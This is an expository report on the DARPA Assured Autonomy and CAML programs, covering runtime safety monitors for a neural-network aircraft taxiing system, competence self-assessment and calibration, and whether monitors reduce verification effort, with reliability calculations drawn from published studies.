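Researchers at the University of California and Boeing first looked for faults before fielding, using the VerifAI toolkit. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran more than 4,000 randomly chosen trials in a flight simulator. They varied the time of day, clouds and rain, and started the aircraft up to 8 m from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first ten seconds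 of the 30-second trial and stay there. It passed in 55.2 percent of the trials and left the runway in 9.1 percent.

The researchers then traced the causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and its errors sent the aircraft off the runway near an intersection where a second runway interrupted the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. These fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, all the failed trials succeeded, so the network alone had caused the failures.

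Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from the whole range of conditions. The pass rate rose to 82 percent, and the aircraft left the runway in 3.9 percent of trials. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions passed 83 percent of trials and left the runway in 0.6 percent, but it still handled the intersection badly. Ordinary work before fielding had removed most of the runway departures, but one in about 170 trials is far too many for an aircraft, even allowing for the awkward starting positions.

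### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Other teams added monitors. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, described a Collins Aerospace design that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline in three independent ways. The first uses satellite navigation, the second detects the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third calculates movement from measured acceleration. A selector uses whichever estimate currently has the smallest likely error. If the aircraft is too far to one side, or would be by the time it stopped, the system orders it to slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary halts on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, and the system uses the result to decide when normal taxiing can resume.

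To provoke failures, the Collins team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reported that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

This worked because the aircraft had another source for the quantity the network was estimating. The design is weaker without satellite navigation. If the painted line is also invisible, only the acceleration measurements remain, and a constant error of 0.01 m/s² grows to 2 m of sideways error in 20 seconds. Cofer himself asked whether engineers can always define monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. They probably can for an aircraft's position on a mapped runway, but satellite navigation can't locate obstacles for the supply vehicle.

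Asaadi and colleagues built a statistical monitor that used the current image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft was more than 2 m from the centerline, or would be during the next two seconds. When the probability reached 30 percent, the monitor ordered the aircraft to slow down or stop. Engineers chose this threshold by judgment, to balance the danger of leaving the runway against the nuisance of frequent stops.

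Simulation tests compared the monitor with the system's own position estimate in conditions not used to develop either one. In this table, "network alone" means an alarm is triggered when the network's estimate exceeds 2 m.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Miss rate: network alone | Miss rate: monitor | False alarm rate: network alone | False alarm rate: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
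| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 am | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 am | 13% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 am | 15% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 99% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear | Clear, 11:45 am | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2% |

Under cloud, a network trained only in clear weather almost never detected that the aircraft was too far out. The monitor caught nearly all of these cases, but it also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases in which the aircraft was correctly positioned. The last row is more worrying, because the monitor still missed one violation in five in clear weather, the kind in which the network was trained. The monitor was also partly a learned system, with 280 decision trees that the team had trained on simulated runway images.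 Asaadi and colleagues called themselves "cautiously optimistic" and acknowledged that their validation was not exhaustive.

The 30 percent threshold may also be too high when the monitor cannot estimate the aircraft's position. The model divides the runway's width into nine zones, two of which are beyond the limit. The team says the model spreads its probability evenly when it receives data unlike those used to build it. If that means equally across the zones, the probability of a violation would be 2/9, or 22 percent, and the threshold rule would not stop the aircraft.

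The program also tested its monitoring software on a small aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the software detected an obstacle as the aircraft taxied, which triggered a maneuver around it. When interference or an obstruction spoiled the camera images, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. These trials took place on the ground, and DARPA published no failure rates with them. They showed that the monitors could run on a real aircraft and trigger sensible responses, but the best evidence on miss rates and false alarms comes from the simulations.

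### Tools and uptake

DARPA described two other demonstrations from the program's first 18 months. HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle center on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. A learned component separated the laser scanner's measurements of the ground from those of possible obstacles, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle departed from its mathematical model. This setup is close to what the supply vehicle would need, although it still assumes that the model is accurate. Teams from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map.

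Neema said after this phase that important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the field. The next phase was to cover more hazards and make the methods more robust to changes in the environment. Cofer said his team's main problem in that phase was collision avoidance, with landing and takeoff decisions as further challenges.

DARPA had promised tools rather than a finished vehicle, and the program produced them. The public Assured Autonomy Tools Portal presents work from the program, including the Collins team's methods for generating monitors and for building assurance cases that a computer can check. Vanderbilt's tools record the data and network version behind each piece of evidence. That record matters for an assurance case that changes, because retraining the network may invalidate some of the case's evidence.

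Research on the taxiing problem has continued outside the Pentagon. NASA (2024) listed it as a "DARPA use case" in its own assurance work. Boeing (2025) reported that a single-engine Cessna had taxied automatically at a NASA site in California, with pilots aboard who mostly kept their hands off the controls. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Boeing was working with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on requirements for safety-related AI. That agency regulates civil aviation, so its interest is weak evidence about military testing.

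There is little evidence that the Pentagon's test organizations used the program's tools. The operational test office posted a description of the program, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), which largely repeats DARPA's account of its goals. The posting shows that the office was following the research, but not that testers had used the tools or accepted a monitor's output as evidence. In 2023, Ellis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Army Research Laboratory, credited the program with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring. They thought engineers still had to work out where such methods fit into designing, buying and maintaining a system.

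## Systems that estimate their own competence: DARPA's CAML program

From a dust alarm, the company waiting for the supply vehicle learns only that the camera images have become unusual. It still doesn't know whether the supplies will arrive. In 2019 DARPA began another program, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), on systems that estimate this for themselves. Competence self-assessment is a system's own estimate, during operation, of

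*P*(success | task, present conditions, training)

or the probability of success given the task, the conditions and the training the system has had. Retraining can change the answer even if the track and the weather stay the same. So can a different definition of success, because "deliver the load" is easier than "deliver the load within two hours". Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, give the example of an aircraft that reports "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes".

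### Limits, familiarity and success

Runtime assurance checks whether the vehicle's state is within its limits, and anomaly detection checks whether the input is unlike the training data, but neither establishes whether the task will succeed.

Suppose the vehicle reaches a muddy slope. Its training photographs include hundreds of muddy slopes, so the images look familiar, and there are no obstacles ahead. But the load is unusually heavy, and the wheels will spin halfway up. Later the vehicle comes to a bright white salt flat, unlike anything in the photographs. The ground is firm and clear of obstacles, and the vehicle would cross it easily.

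| Scene | Is the state within limits? | Is the input unlike the training data? | Will the task succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy slope, heavy load | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Empty salt flat | Yes | Yes | Probably |

An anomaly detector would raise an alarm on the salt flat but not on the slope, which is the opposite of what people who need the supplies would want.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022), the same team, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, found a similar pattern with a simulated robot arm that had 30 seconds to push a ball to a target. They trained several neural networks to predict the arm's movements. When the networks disagreed, the situation was probably unfamiliar, and when each network predicted a wide spread of results, it was noisy.

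| Situation | Uncertainty from unfamiliarity (bits) | Uncertainty from noise (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no added noise | 0.376 | 0.129 | 99.6% |
| Familiar, noisy | 0.508 | 0.286 | 75.2% |
| Unfamiliar, no added noise | 0.690 | 0.153 | 84.3% |

The forecast was lower in the noisy situation the networks had trained on than in the unfamiliar one. But the team did not compare these forecasts with the arm's actual success rate. The 84.3 percent forecast is the least trustworthy, because it comes from networks working outside the range of their training data.

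### Calibration

Ratings are calibrated if they match how often the rated missions succeed. Of 100 missions that the supply vehicle rates at 0.9, about 90 should succeed, though the number will usually vary by chance between 84 and 96. If only 60 succeed, the ratings are too high, and a commander who planned for 10 failed deliveries will have 40.

High ratings take the most data to check. Suppose the vehicle rates 100 missions at 0.99 and three of them fail. Even if 0.99 is correct, three or more failures would occur about 8 percent of the time, so the commander can't yet tell whether the true figure is 0.99 or 0.97. Missions with lower ratings don't help distinguish the two.

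A calibrated rating may still be useless. If 70 percent of all missions succeed and the vehicle rates every one of them at 0.7, its ratings are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose between tonight's route and tomorrow's. The Brier score takes account of both problems. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and averages the squared difference between the rating and the result, so lower is better:

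| Ratings | Missions that succeed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Half at 0.9 and half at 0.5 | 90% and 50%, so 70% overall | 0.17 |
| All at 0.9 | 60% | 0.33 |
| All at 0.5 | 60% | 0.25 |

The vehicle with the misleading rating of 0.9 would have done better to rate every mission at 0.5.

In their paper on generative models, Acharya and colleagues trained a neural network to simulate the robot arm, ran the simulation repeatedly from the same starting position, and used the share of successful runs as the forecast. Over 1,000 starting conditions, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.088, better than the 0.199 for a simulator with no memory of earlier movements and the 0.162 for one that gave only a yes or a no. The team's simulator was also the best calibrated of the three, though its calibration was imperfect.

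Those comparisons favor the team's method, but the score of 0.088 is hard to interpret without the arm's success rate. If the arm succeeded 90 percent of the time, a constant rating of 0.9 would score 0.09. The team acknowledged that this simulator accounted for noise but not unfamiliar conditions.

### What a CAML system had to report

According to DARPA's web page for CAML, existing learning systems could not communicate their strategies, how complete their training was for a given task, what might influence their actions, or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. The program aimed to build systems that could communicate all four.

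DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a record of the solicitation and contracts, lists four areas of work. The first was a memory of the conditions in which the system had operated, including conditions that users specified in advance and ones that the system discovered. In the second, the system would summarize its behavior as strategies and identify what controlled them. DARPA's example for a self-driving car was "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." The third would combine the memory and the strategies into competency statements that people could understand. The fourth was demonstrations on military platforms. DARPA planned three years of research and one of demonstrations, and awarded contracts worth $20.9 million to SRI International, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems.

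The program manager, Jiangying Zhou, gave an example of such statements in DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). A passenger has to choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

The second car is probably the better choice. If it made one error in 99 attempts, its true error rate could be nearly 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, but that is still half the first car's rate. This assumes the attempts were independent and all made on similar nights. The chance of a safe trip also depends on the brakes, the other traffic, and what the car does after mistaking a person for an object.

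### BAE Systems' driving network

BAE Systems worked with a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. An obstacle within 8 m required a maneuver. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, described how the team built the reports:

1. The team generated 80,000 images in a simulator, in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.
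2. It measured the network's errors on the training images and recorded which neurons were active for each image. It grouped similar patterns of activity and called each group a strategy.
3. It applied a statistical method, better known for sorting documents into topics, to find the conditions that mattered. Because the method also used the errors and strategies, it could pick out conditions that affected the network and not merely the look of the picture.
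4. It trained further models to predict the network's error and strategy from those conditions.

In operation, the system identifies the conditions in a new image and predicts how well the network will do. If the network is likely to judge a close obstacle as far away, the system suggests an alternative. It can also detect when the network's strategy doesn't match the conditions. For example, if the network normally uses strategy 8 only in sunshine but uses it at night, something is probably wrong, even before anyone knows whether the distance is correct.

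Planer and Sierchio reported these results. The coverage figure is from the program's second year.

| Measure | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that control competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | Whether performance falls within the predicted band | 80% for a summary over a few combinations of conditions, 99% with all the detail |

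A forecast that allows for several strategies is easier to get right than one that names a single strategy, so the 100 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. The two fidelity figures matter more because the program wanted statements people could understand. Short summaries like "worse in the dark" are easy to understand, but they were noticeably less accurate than the full calculation, which no driver could read.

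The team also measured the network's competence on its own training images. Networks usually make fewer errors on such images than on new ones, so the resulting ratings may be too optimistic. Planer and Sierchio referred readers to conference talks and posters for details of the evaluation, and did not give the number of trials or list the conditions they scored.

### An army in a video game

SRI's Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) studied a learned agent that commands an army in the strategy game StarCraft II in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They credit a DARPA contract without naming CAML, but the work closely matches the program's aims. The agent had to destroy an enemy building, and on the way it could capture other buildings that gave it tanks or aircraft. In 1,000 runs of randomly varied scenarios, it destroyed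 the target in 36 percent, lost all its forces in 25 percent and ran out of time in the rest.

An average of 36 percent is of little use to a commander who wants to know about one particular battle. Sequeira and colleagues therefore calculated several measures at every step of every run. One was value, the agent's learned estimate of how well things would go from then on. Another was confidence, which measured how strongly the agent preferred one action to the others and ranged from −1, if all the actions were equally likely, to 1, if the agent was certain to choose a particular action.

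They then grouped the runs using only these measures. The groups separated runs that began with one type of infantry from runs that began with another. The groups also showed that the agent did well after it captured aircraft but mostly let captured tanks wander about. An operator could use this to decide which battles to give the agent, and its developers could see that it needed more training with tanks.

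An agent can be decisive and wrong, so confidence in this sense is not a probability of success. In one group of runs, the agent usually captured aircraft and used them to destroy the target, and its average confidence was 0.36. In another, the infantry either attacked an undefended target or died attacking something else, and the average was 0.31. The agent's value estimates differed much more between the groups, at 0.04 and −0.39. But these are estimates of the game's rewards, and the developers would have to compare them with results to turn them into a probability such as "60 percent likely to win".

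### Conditions that the designers had already varied

Scoring coverage requires a list of the conditions that control performance. In a simulator, the obvious list is the settings the engineers varied, such as rain, snow, dusk and night. If BAE Systems used such a list, its 95 percent score means the system identified nearly all the conditions the engineers had built in. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the system would find a condition nobody had thought of.

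The other experiments have the same limit, because the researchers chose which conditions to vary. The SRI team randomized the starting infantry and the buildings available for capture. Charles River Analytics, which also worked on CAML, varied how slippery the floor was and trained an agent that took the shortest path around obstacles on a normal floor and kept well away from them on a slippery one.

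DARPA had asked for more than this, because it wanted the memory to include conditions the system discovered for itself. A fair test would have one team build the self-assessment and another secretly add a condition, such as a smear of oil on the lens. The system would pass if its reports picked out the smeared images and lowered their ratings. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program* reproduces a plan that might have come closer to such a test. Proposers would choose the systems for the initial tests, but the final tests would use government platforms and applications.

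According to Shephard Media, BAE Systems said in July 2020 that its first software release could detect an environment the system had not been trained for. That ability might detect the oil on the lens, but it would not show whether the vehicle could still complete its delivery, because an unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to failure.

### Updating the estimate during a mission

A rating calculated before departure can soon be out of date. If a landslide covers the supply vehicle's track ten minutes after it leaves, that morning's rating of 0.9 no longer applies. The system could recalculate constantly, but each rating may require hundreds of simulated missions, and the onboard computer is also needed for other tasks.

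Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, proposed recalculating only after a surprise. Before departure, the system simulates the mission and stores what it expects to observe at each step. During the mission, it compares each observation with the stored prediction by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes that were less likely than the one that occurred. Suppose the prediction for the number of craters in view is:

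| Craters in view | Predicted probability | Total probability of less likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 |

At the experiment's threshold of 0.05, one or four craters would trigger new simulations and a new rating, but two or three would not. The rating can go up as well as down, so a track that is clearer than expected may let the operator give the vehicle more freedom.

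Conlon and colleagues simulated deliveries on a 50-by-50 grid, with craters that could damage the vehicle and dust that interfered with its sensors. The vehicle either chose one of three destinations at random, chose the one rated highest at the start, or kept updating the ratings and switched when another destination became better. Each method was tested in 100 attempts. When the obstacles stayed put, both methods that used ratings led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between them. When the obstacles moved without warning at step 10, updating the ratings led to significantly more deliveries than either of the other methods.

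The comparison shows that updating can help, but the test conditions favored it. The experimenters changed the craters and dust, the same features they had told the system to watch. The onboard simulator matched the test world except for the new obstacles. A real vehicle's simulator would be less accurate, and a list of craters and dust zones might not reveal its errors.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a later paper with tests on live robots, still leaves designers to choose what the system should monitor. It also explains how the rating is calculated, and the rating is not strictly a probability of success. Each simulated result counts for more the further it is from the user's target. Suppose 90 percent of the supply vehicle's simulated deliveries arrive 4 minutes early and 10 percent arrive 45 minutes late. The formula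 adds one to the margin of each good result but not to that of a bad one, so the good results weigh 0.9 × (4 + 1) = 4.5 and the bad ones 0.1 × 45 = 4.5. These weights are equal, so the rating is well below the success rate of 0.9. A commander may well want a long delay to count for more than a short one, but nobody can check such a rating simply by counting successful deliveries, and an operator who reads 0.6 as a 60 percent chance of success will misunderstand it.

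### Trust or the limits of testing

In announcing the program, DARPA argued that effective teams depend on trust, that trust depends partly on understanding each member's competence, and that machines could not tell their human partners when rain or poor light made the machines less reliable. The announcement doesn't mention testing. Zhou wanted people to know when to let a machine work alone and when to supervise it. In 2016, the Defense Science Board had recommended self-monitoring partly for a similar reason, to help people decide when to rely on a machine.

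DARPA did raise testing in the solicitation it posted in February 2019. It wrote that users had to rely on traditional verification and validation to predict a system's competence, and that the complexity of learning systems and their surroundings had made this "increasingly unrealistic for end users". As a result, operators had to mediate the machine's actions, which was a poor use of people. Test officials had been making a similar argument about verification and validation since 2010.

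The words "for end users" narrow the claim. A lieutenant deciding whether to send out a supply vehicle tonight can't run a test program first. Even if testers had verified the vehicle thoroughly, their results would mostly be averages over many conditions, and the lieutenant needs an estimate for this load on this road tonight. The solicitation doesn't claim that test organizations are unable to verify learning systems before fielding. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) also described the difficulty as one for human operators and summed up the program as an attempt to improve human-machine teaming.

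DARPA planned to score the accuracy of a machine's statements about its competence, not how people perceived that competence. Testers would want accurate statements too, but the uses DARPA listed were choosing the right machine for a task, deciding how much autonomy to allow it and adapting its behavior to the conditions. DARPA did not list certification or a reduction in testing. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a summary of the program later posted by the Pentagon's operational test office, repeated the argument about trust but did not mention using machines' statements as test evidence.

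The limits of testing were part of the reasoning behind CAML, but its main purpose was teaming. They were a much stronger motive for Assured Autonomy, whose announcement explicitly cited the limits of physical trials.

Some evidence suggests that such reports help people. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes an experiment in which 255 paid online participants decided in 40 cases whether to send out a simulated delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. Participants who received the truck's self-assessments scored much better than the others and took about as long to decide, though their trust in the truck rose less. It is not established that CAML funded this work, and the participants were not soldiers, but the result supports the program's assumption that a machine's estimate can improve a person's decision.

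### Perceived and actual competence

A better decision depends on the estimate being right, and in 2025 researchers were still working on how to establish that. In an August 2025 version of *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) distinguished a system's perceived competence from its actual competence and wrote that it is generally difficult to tell whether an assessment is correct.

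They divided self-assessment into five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning software, the quality of the system's model of the world, the system's fit with what the user intended, and its past experience. A supply vehicle could do well on expected outcome but badly on fit with the user's intent. If it misread the name of its destination, it might accurately estimate a 95 percent chance of arriving, but at the wrong village.

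Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed calculations for only two of the factors, the expected outcome and the planning software. In simulations, both indicators changed as intended when the task changed. The other three factors still posed basic problems, although Conlon and colleagues' surprise measure is one attempt to assess the quality of the model. Israelsen and colleagues also thought important work remained on how self-assessment relates to formal methods for certifying autonomous systems.

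These calculations are for systems that plan with an explicit model of the task. A language-model agent plans and acts by generating text, and may have no such model to run simulations on. If asked for its chance of success, it generates the answer as text too, and nothing in that process guarantees that an estimate of 0.9 means it will succeed nine times in ten.

The only way to find out is to compare ratings with results, as for the supply vehicle. Testers would record the agent's rating before each of several hundred tasks, check each result without relying on the agent's judgment, and count the successes at each rating level. They would have to repeat this for each new version of the agent, because a version that succeeds more often may also be more overconfident about the tasks it still fails.

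## Whether a monitor replaces verification or moves the problem

Somebody has to show that a monitor works, whether it calculates stopping distances or estimates the chance of success. Monitoring reduces the total work only if the monitor is easier to verify than the learning system, and engineers disagree about whether it is.

### The argument for replacement

Checking a system's behavior is often easier than producing it. The supply vehicle's camera software has to recognize obstacles of every shape in every light, but its monitor only has to calculate whether the vehicle can stop before the nearest solid surface. Engineers can read that calculation, prove it correct and leave it unchanged for years. Clark and colleagues wanted to shift effort to such a mechanism because it was "more provable". A certification panel at a 2019 workshop reached a similar view. The panel thought that it might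 be impossible to verify that an autonomous system is safe enough, and that engineers might then need runtime assurance to bound its behavior (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2019, *Panel Summaries and Notes*).

Nuclear engineers faced the same choice in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British power station. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes its two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might have been able to claim that its design had no faults.

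Aviation guidelines also allow this kind of exchange. An aircraft system that needs the highest level of assurance, Level A, can consist of a main channel built only to Level C and a monitor built to Level A. On this view, once engineers have verified the small monitor, the system will be safe even if the large main channel is unverifiable, changes every month or contains hostile code.

### The argument for displacement

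A monitor has to work in the same conditions as the system it checks, such as the dust around a camera. The monitor's program may be provably correct for the inputs it receives, but those inputs come from sensors operating in conditions that nobody listed in advance.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that any system that interacts with the world needs a model of it. In an autonomous vehicle, learned perception software usually builds that model. Engineers in the tradition of dependable computing hold that nobody can assure the model's accuracy, because they require a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave. Bloomfield and Rushby write in their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), that such an understanding is considered infeasible for machine learning.

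A monitor also needs a model of the world if it has to know where the obstacles are. If it gets that model from a second learned component, engineers have the same verification problem with that component. If it uses a simple sensor, its model is easier to trust but leaves out whatever the sensor can't detect.

The monitor may even be harder to test than the camera software. It matters only when that software fails, which tends to happen in unusual scenes. The monitor's reliability in ordinary scenes is therefore poor evidence that it will work when the camera software fails.

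### Counting the trials

Suppose the camera software fails on a fraction *p* of runs, and the monitor misses a fraction *q* of those failures. Undetected failures then occur on a fraction *pq* of runs. If *p* and *q* are both 1/1,000, there is one undetected failure in a million runs.

By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need about 3,000 failures, all of them caught, to show that *q* is at most 1/1,000. At one failure per 1,000 runs, it takes 3 million runs to collect them. The engineers could instead treat the vehicle and its monitor as a single system and test directly for undetected failures. Showing that these occur no more than once in a million runs also takes 3 million runs without one. The two numbers are always equal:

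failures needed = 3/*q*

runs needed = (3/*q*)/*p* = 3/(*pq*)

Measuring the monitor separately therefore saves no testing time if the failures occur at their natural rate. At ten minutes a run, both tests would keep one vehicle busy for 57 years. Improving the camera software makes *q* even harder to measure. If the software failed only once in 10,000 runs, collecting 3,000 failures would take 30 million runs, although a higher miss rate would then be acceptable.

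Engineers can save time by provoking failures. They could cover the camera and drive the vehicle at barrels, so that every run tests the monitor. If the monitor catches all of 3,000 such failures, *q* is probably below 1/1,000. If the vehicle also completes 3,000 ordinary runs without a failure, *p* is probably below 1/1,000 too. The 6,000 runs would take six weeks.

The combined claim is slightly weaker than its parts. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for combining confidence bounds on two channels, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which also works here. If engineers are 95 percent confident of each bound, they can be at least 90 percent confident that *pq* is below one in a million.

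Proof could save even more testing, because an engineer who proves that the monitor never misses a certain kind of failure doesn't have to collect examples of it.

### What provoked failures leave out

The six-week test is valid only if the provoked failures resemble the natural ones. Suppose the monitor misses one solid obstacle in 10,000 but half of all coils of wire. If the engineers use only barrels and logs, the monitor will probably catch all 3,000, and they will conclude that *q* is below 1/1,000. But if a fifth of the camera software's natural failures involve wire, the true miss rate is

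*q* = 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1

Undetected failures would then occur about once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often as the engineers claimed.

Engineers can provoke a failure in a test without reproducing what would cause it in the field. A cloth over the camera leaves the laser scanner clean, for example, while a dust storm degrades both. A simulator can produce millions of failures, but only from causes its programmers included. An opponent will look for scenes that defeat the camera and the monitor together, and a test that makes only one of them fail may never include such scenes.

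The mix of failures also changes whenever developers retrain the system. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, called the hope of measuring *p* and *q* separately "illusory", because a monitor's miss rate depends on the system it watches. To test this, they trained a neural network to drive in a simulator and saved it at five stages of its training. The monitor was a program with no learned parts that detected obstacles with a simulated laser scanner and applied the brakes. Each version of the network attempted 2,400 trips without the monitor, and the researchers then replayed the trips with the monitor on.

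These are the results for the second and fifth versions, the two safest:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor's miss rate | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 24% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 43% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 25% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 40% | 0.204 |

More training eliminated many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones it couldn't prevent. In the heavier traffic, the fifth version of the network crashed 26 percent less often than the second without the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both versions used it. Engineers who reused the monitor's miss rate from the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate with the monitor by 39 percent.

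The simulated car crashed every few kilometers at best, which is far worse than any real product. The experiment also didn't allow the monitor's braking to cause accidents. Terrosi and colleagues presented the result as proof that the effect exists and made no claim about how common it is.

Even so, the result limits one advantage of runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues had pointed out that engineers can change the untrusted component without repeating the safety verification. This holds when a proof covers everything the component might do, but if the evidence is a measured miss rate, engineers have to measure it again after each retraining.

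### A simple channel that may be perfect

Two programs may fail together much more often than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose one demand in 100 is difficult, and each program independently fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and on no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of all demands, or one in 10,000, whereas they would fail together only once in a million if their failures were independent across all demands.

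Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this when one of the two channels is very simple. Channel A is complicated, and it fails on a share *p*ₐ of demands. For the simple channel B, they used the probability *p*ᵦ that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, however rare. This probability can be interpreted as the share of programs containing a fault among all those that the same development process might have produced.

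The argument has four steps:

1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The chance that the pair fails is then no more than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. It is the same on every demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the pair fails on at most *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ of demands.

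The evidence for *p*ᵦ comes from proofs, inspection of the design, and tests in which B never fails, so nobody has to collect A's failures, which the calculation with *pq* requires.

The bound assumes that *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are known, when in practice assessors have only beliefs about them. One discovery, such as a misunderstood requirement, could reduce their confidence in both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore added a term *C* for causes of failure common to the two:

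chance of failure ≤ *C* + *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ

They suggested 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*ₐ and 10⁻² for *p*ᵦ as plausible and conservative values. The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands, and half of it comes from common causes. Making B simpler or testing A for longer would not reduce that half.

They derived a similar formula for a system in which a monitor watches a main channel. In this formula, the common term covers shared equipment, such as sensors. They thought careful design could make this term small, and that 1 in 1,000 was a plausible probability that the monitor is imperfect.

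### Why a learned monitor does not qualify

If B fails once in testing, it is certainly imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby wrote that engineers must then replace the whole channel. A learned monitor that catches 99.9 percent of failures in trials may be very useful, but its misses make *p*ᵦ equal to 1. The bound is then *p*ₐ × 1, the failure rate without any monitor.

The case for a learned monitor that has not yet missed anything is only slightly stronger. Assessors can't inspect its design for rare faults, so they have little evidence beyond the test results. Littlewood and Rushby thought a claim of perfection most plausible for a channel that is very simple or has a computer-checked proof, and preferably both. A tiny network with a proven safety property might qualify, but one that interprets camera images would not.

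In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate low enough to be practically the same as perfection. A monitor that misses one failure in 1,000 falls far short of that standard.

Even a perfect monitor checks only the property its designers chose. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby noted that the monitor had done what its requirements specified, and that the mistake was in the requirements.

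They concluded that engineers can't call the match between a checked property and the real danger perfect, because it varies from one occasion to the next. Someone has to estimate how reliable the match is. The supply vehicle's stopping calculation may well be perfect, but the assumption that every obstacle reflects enough laser light for the scanner to detect it can only be reliable to some degree, and for a coil of wire it may not be reliable at all.

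### How learned monitors perform on unfamiliar inputs

Developers use learned monitors anyway, because for many tasks no simple sensor can measure what needs to be checked. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it monitors and predicts how risky that component's output is. The system can then switch to another component or restrict its own actions.

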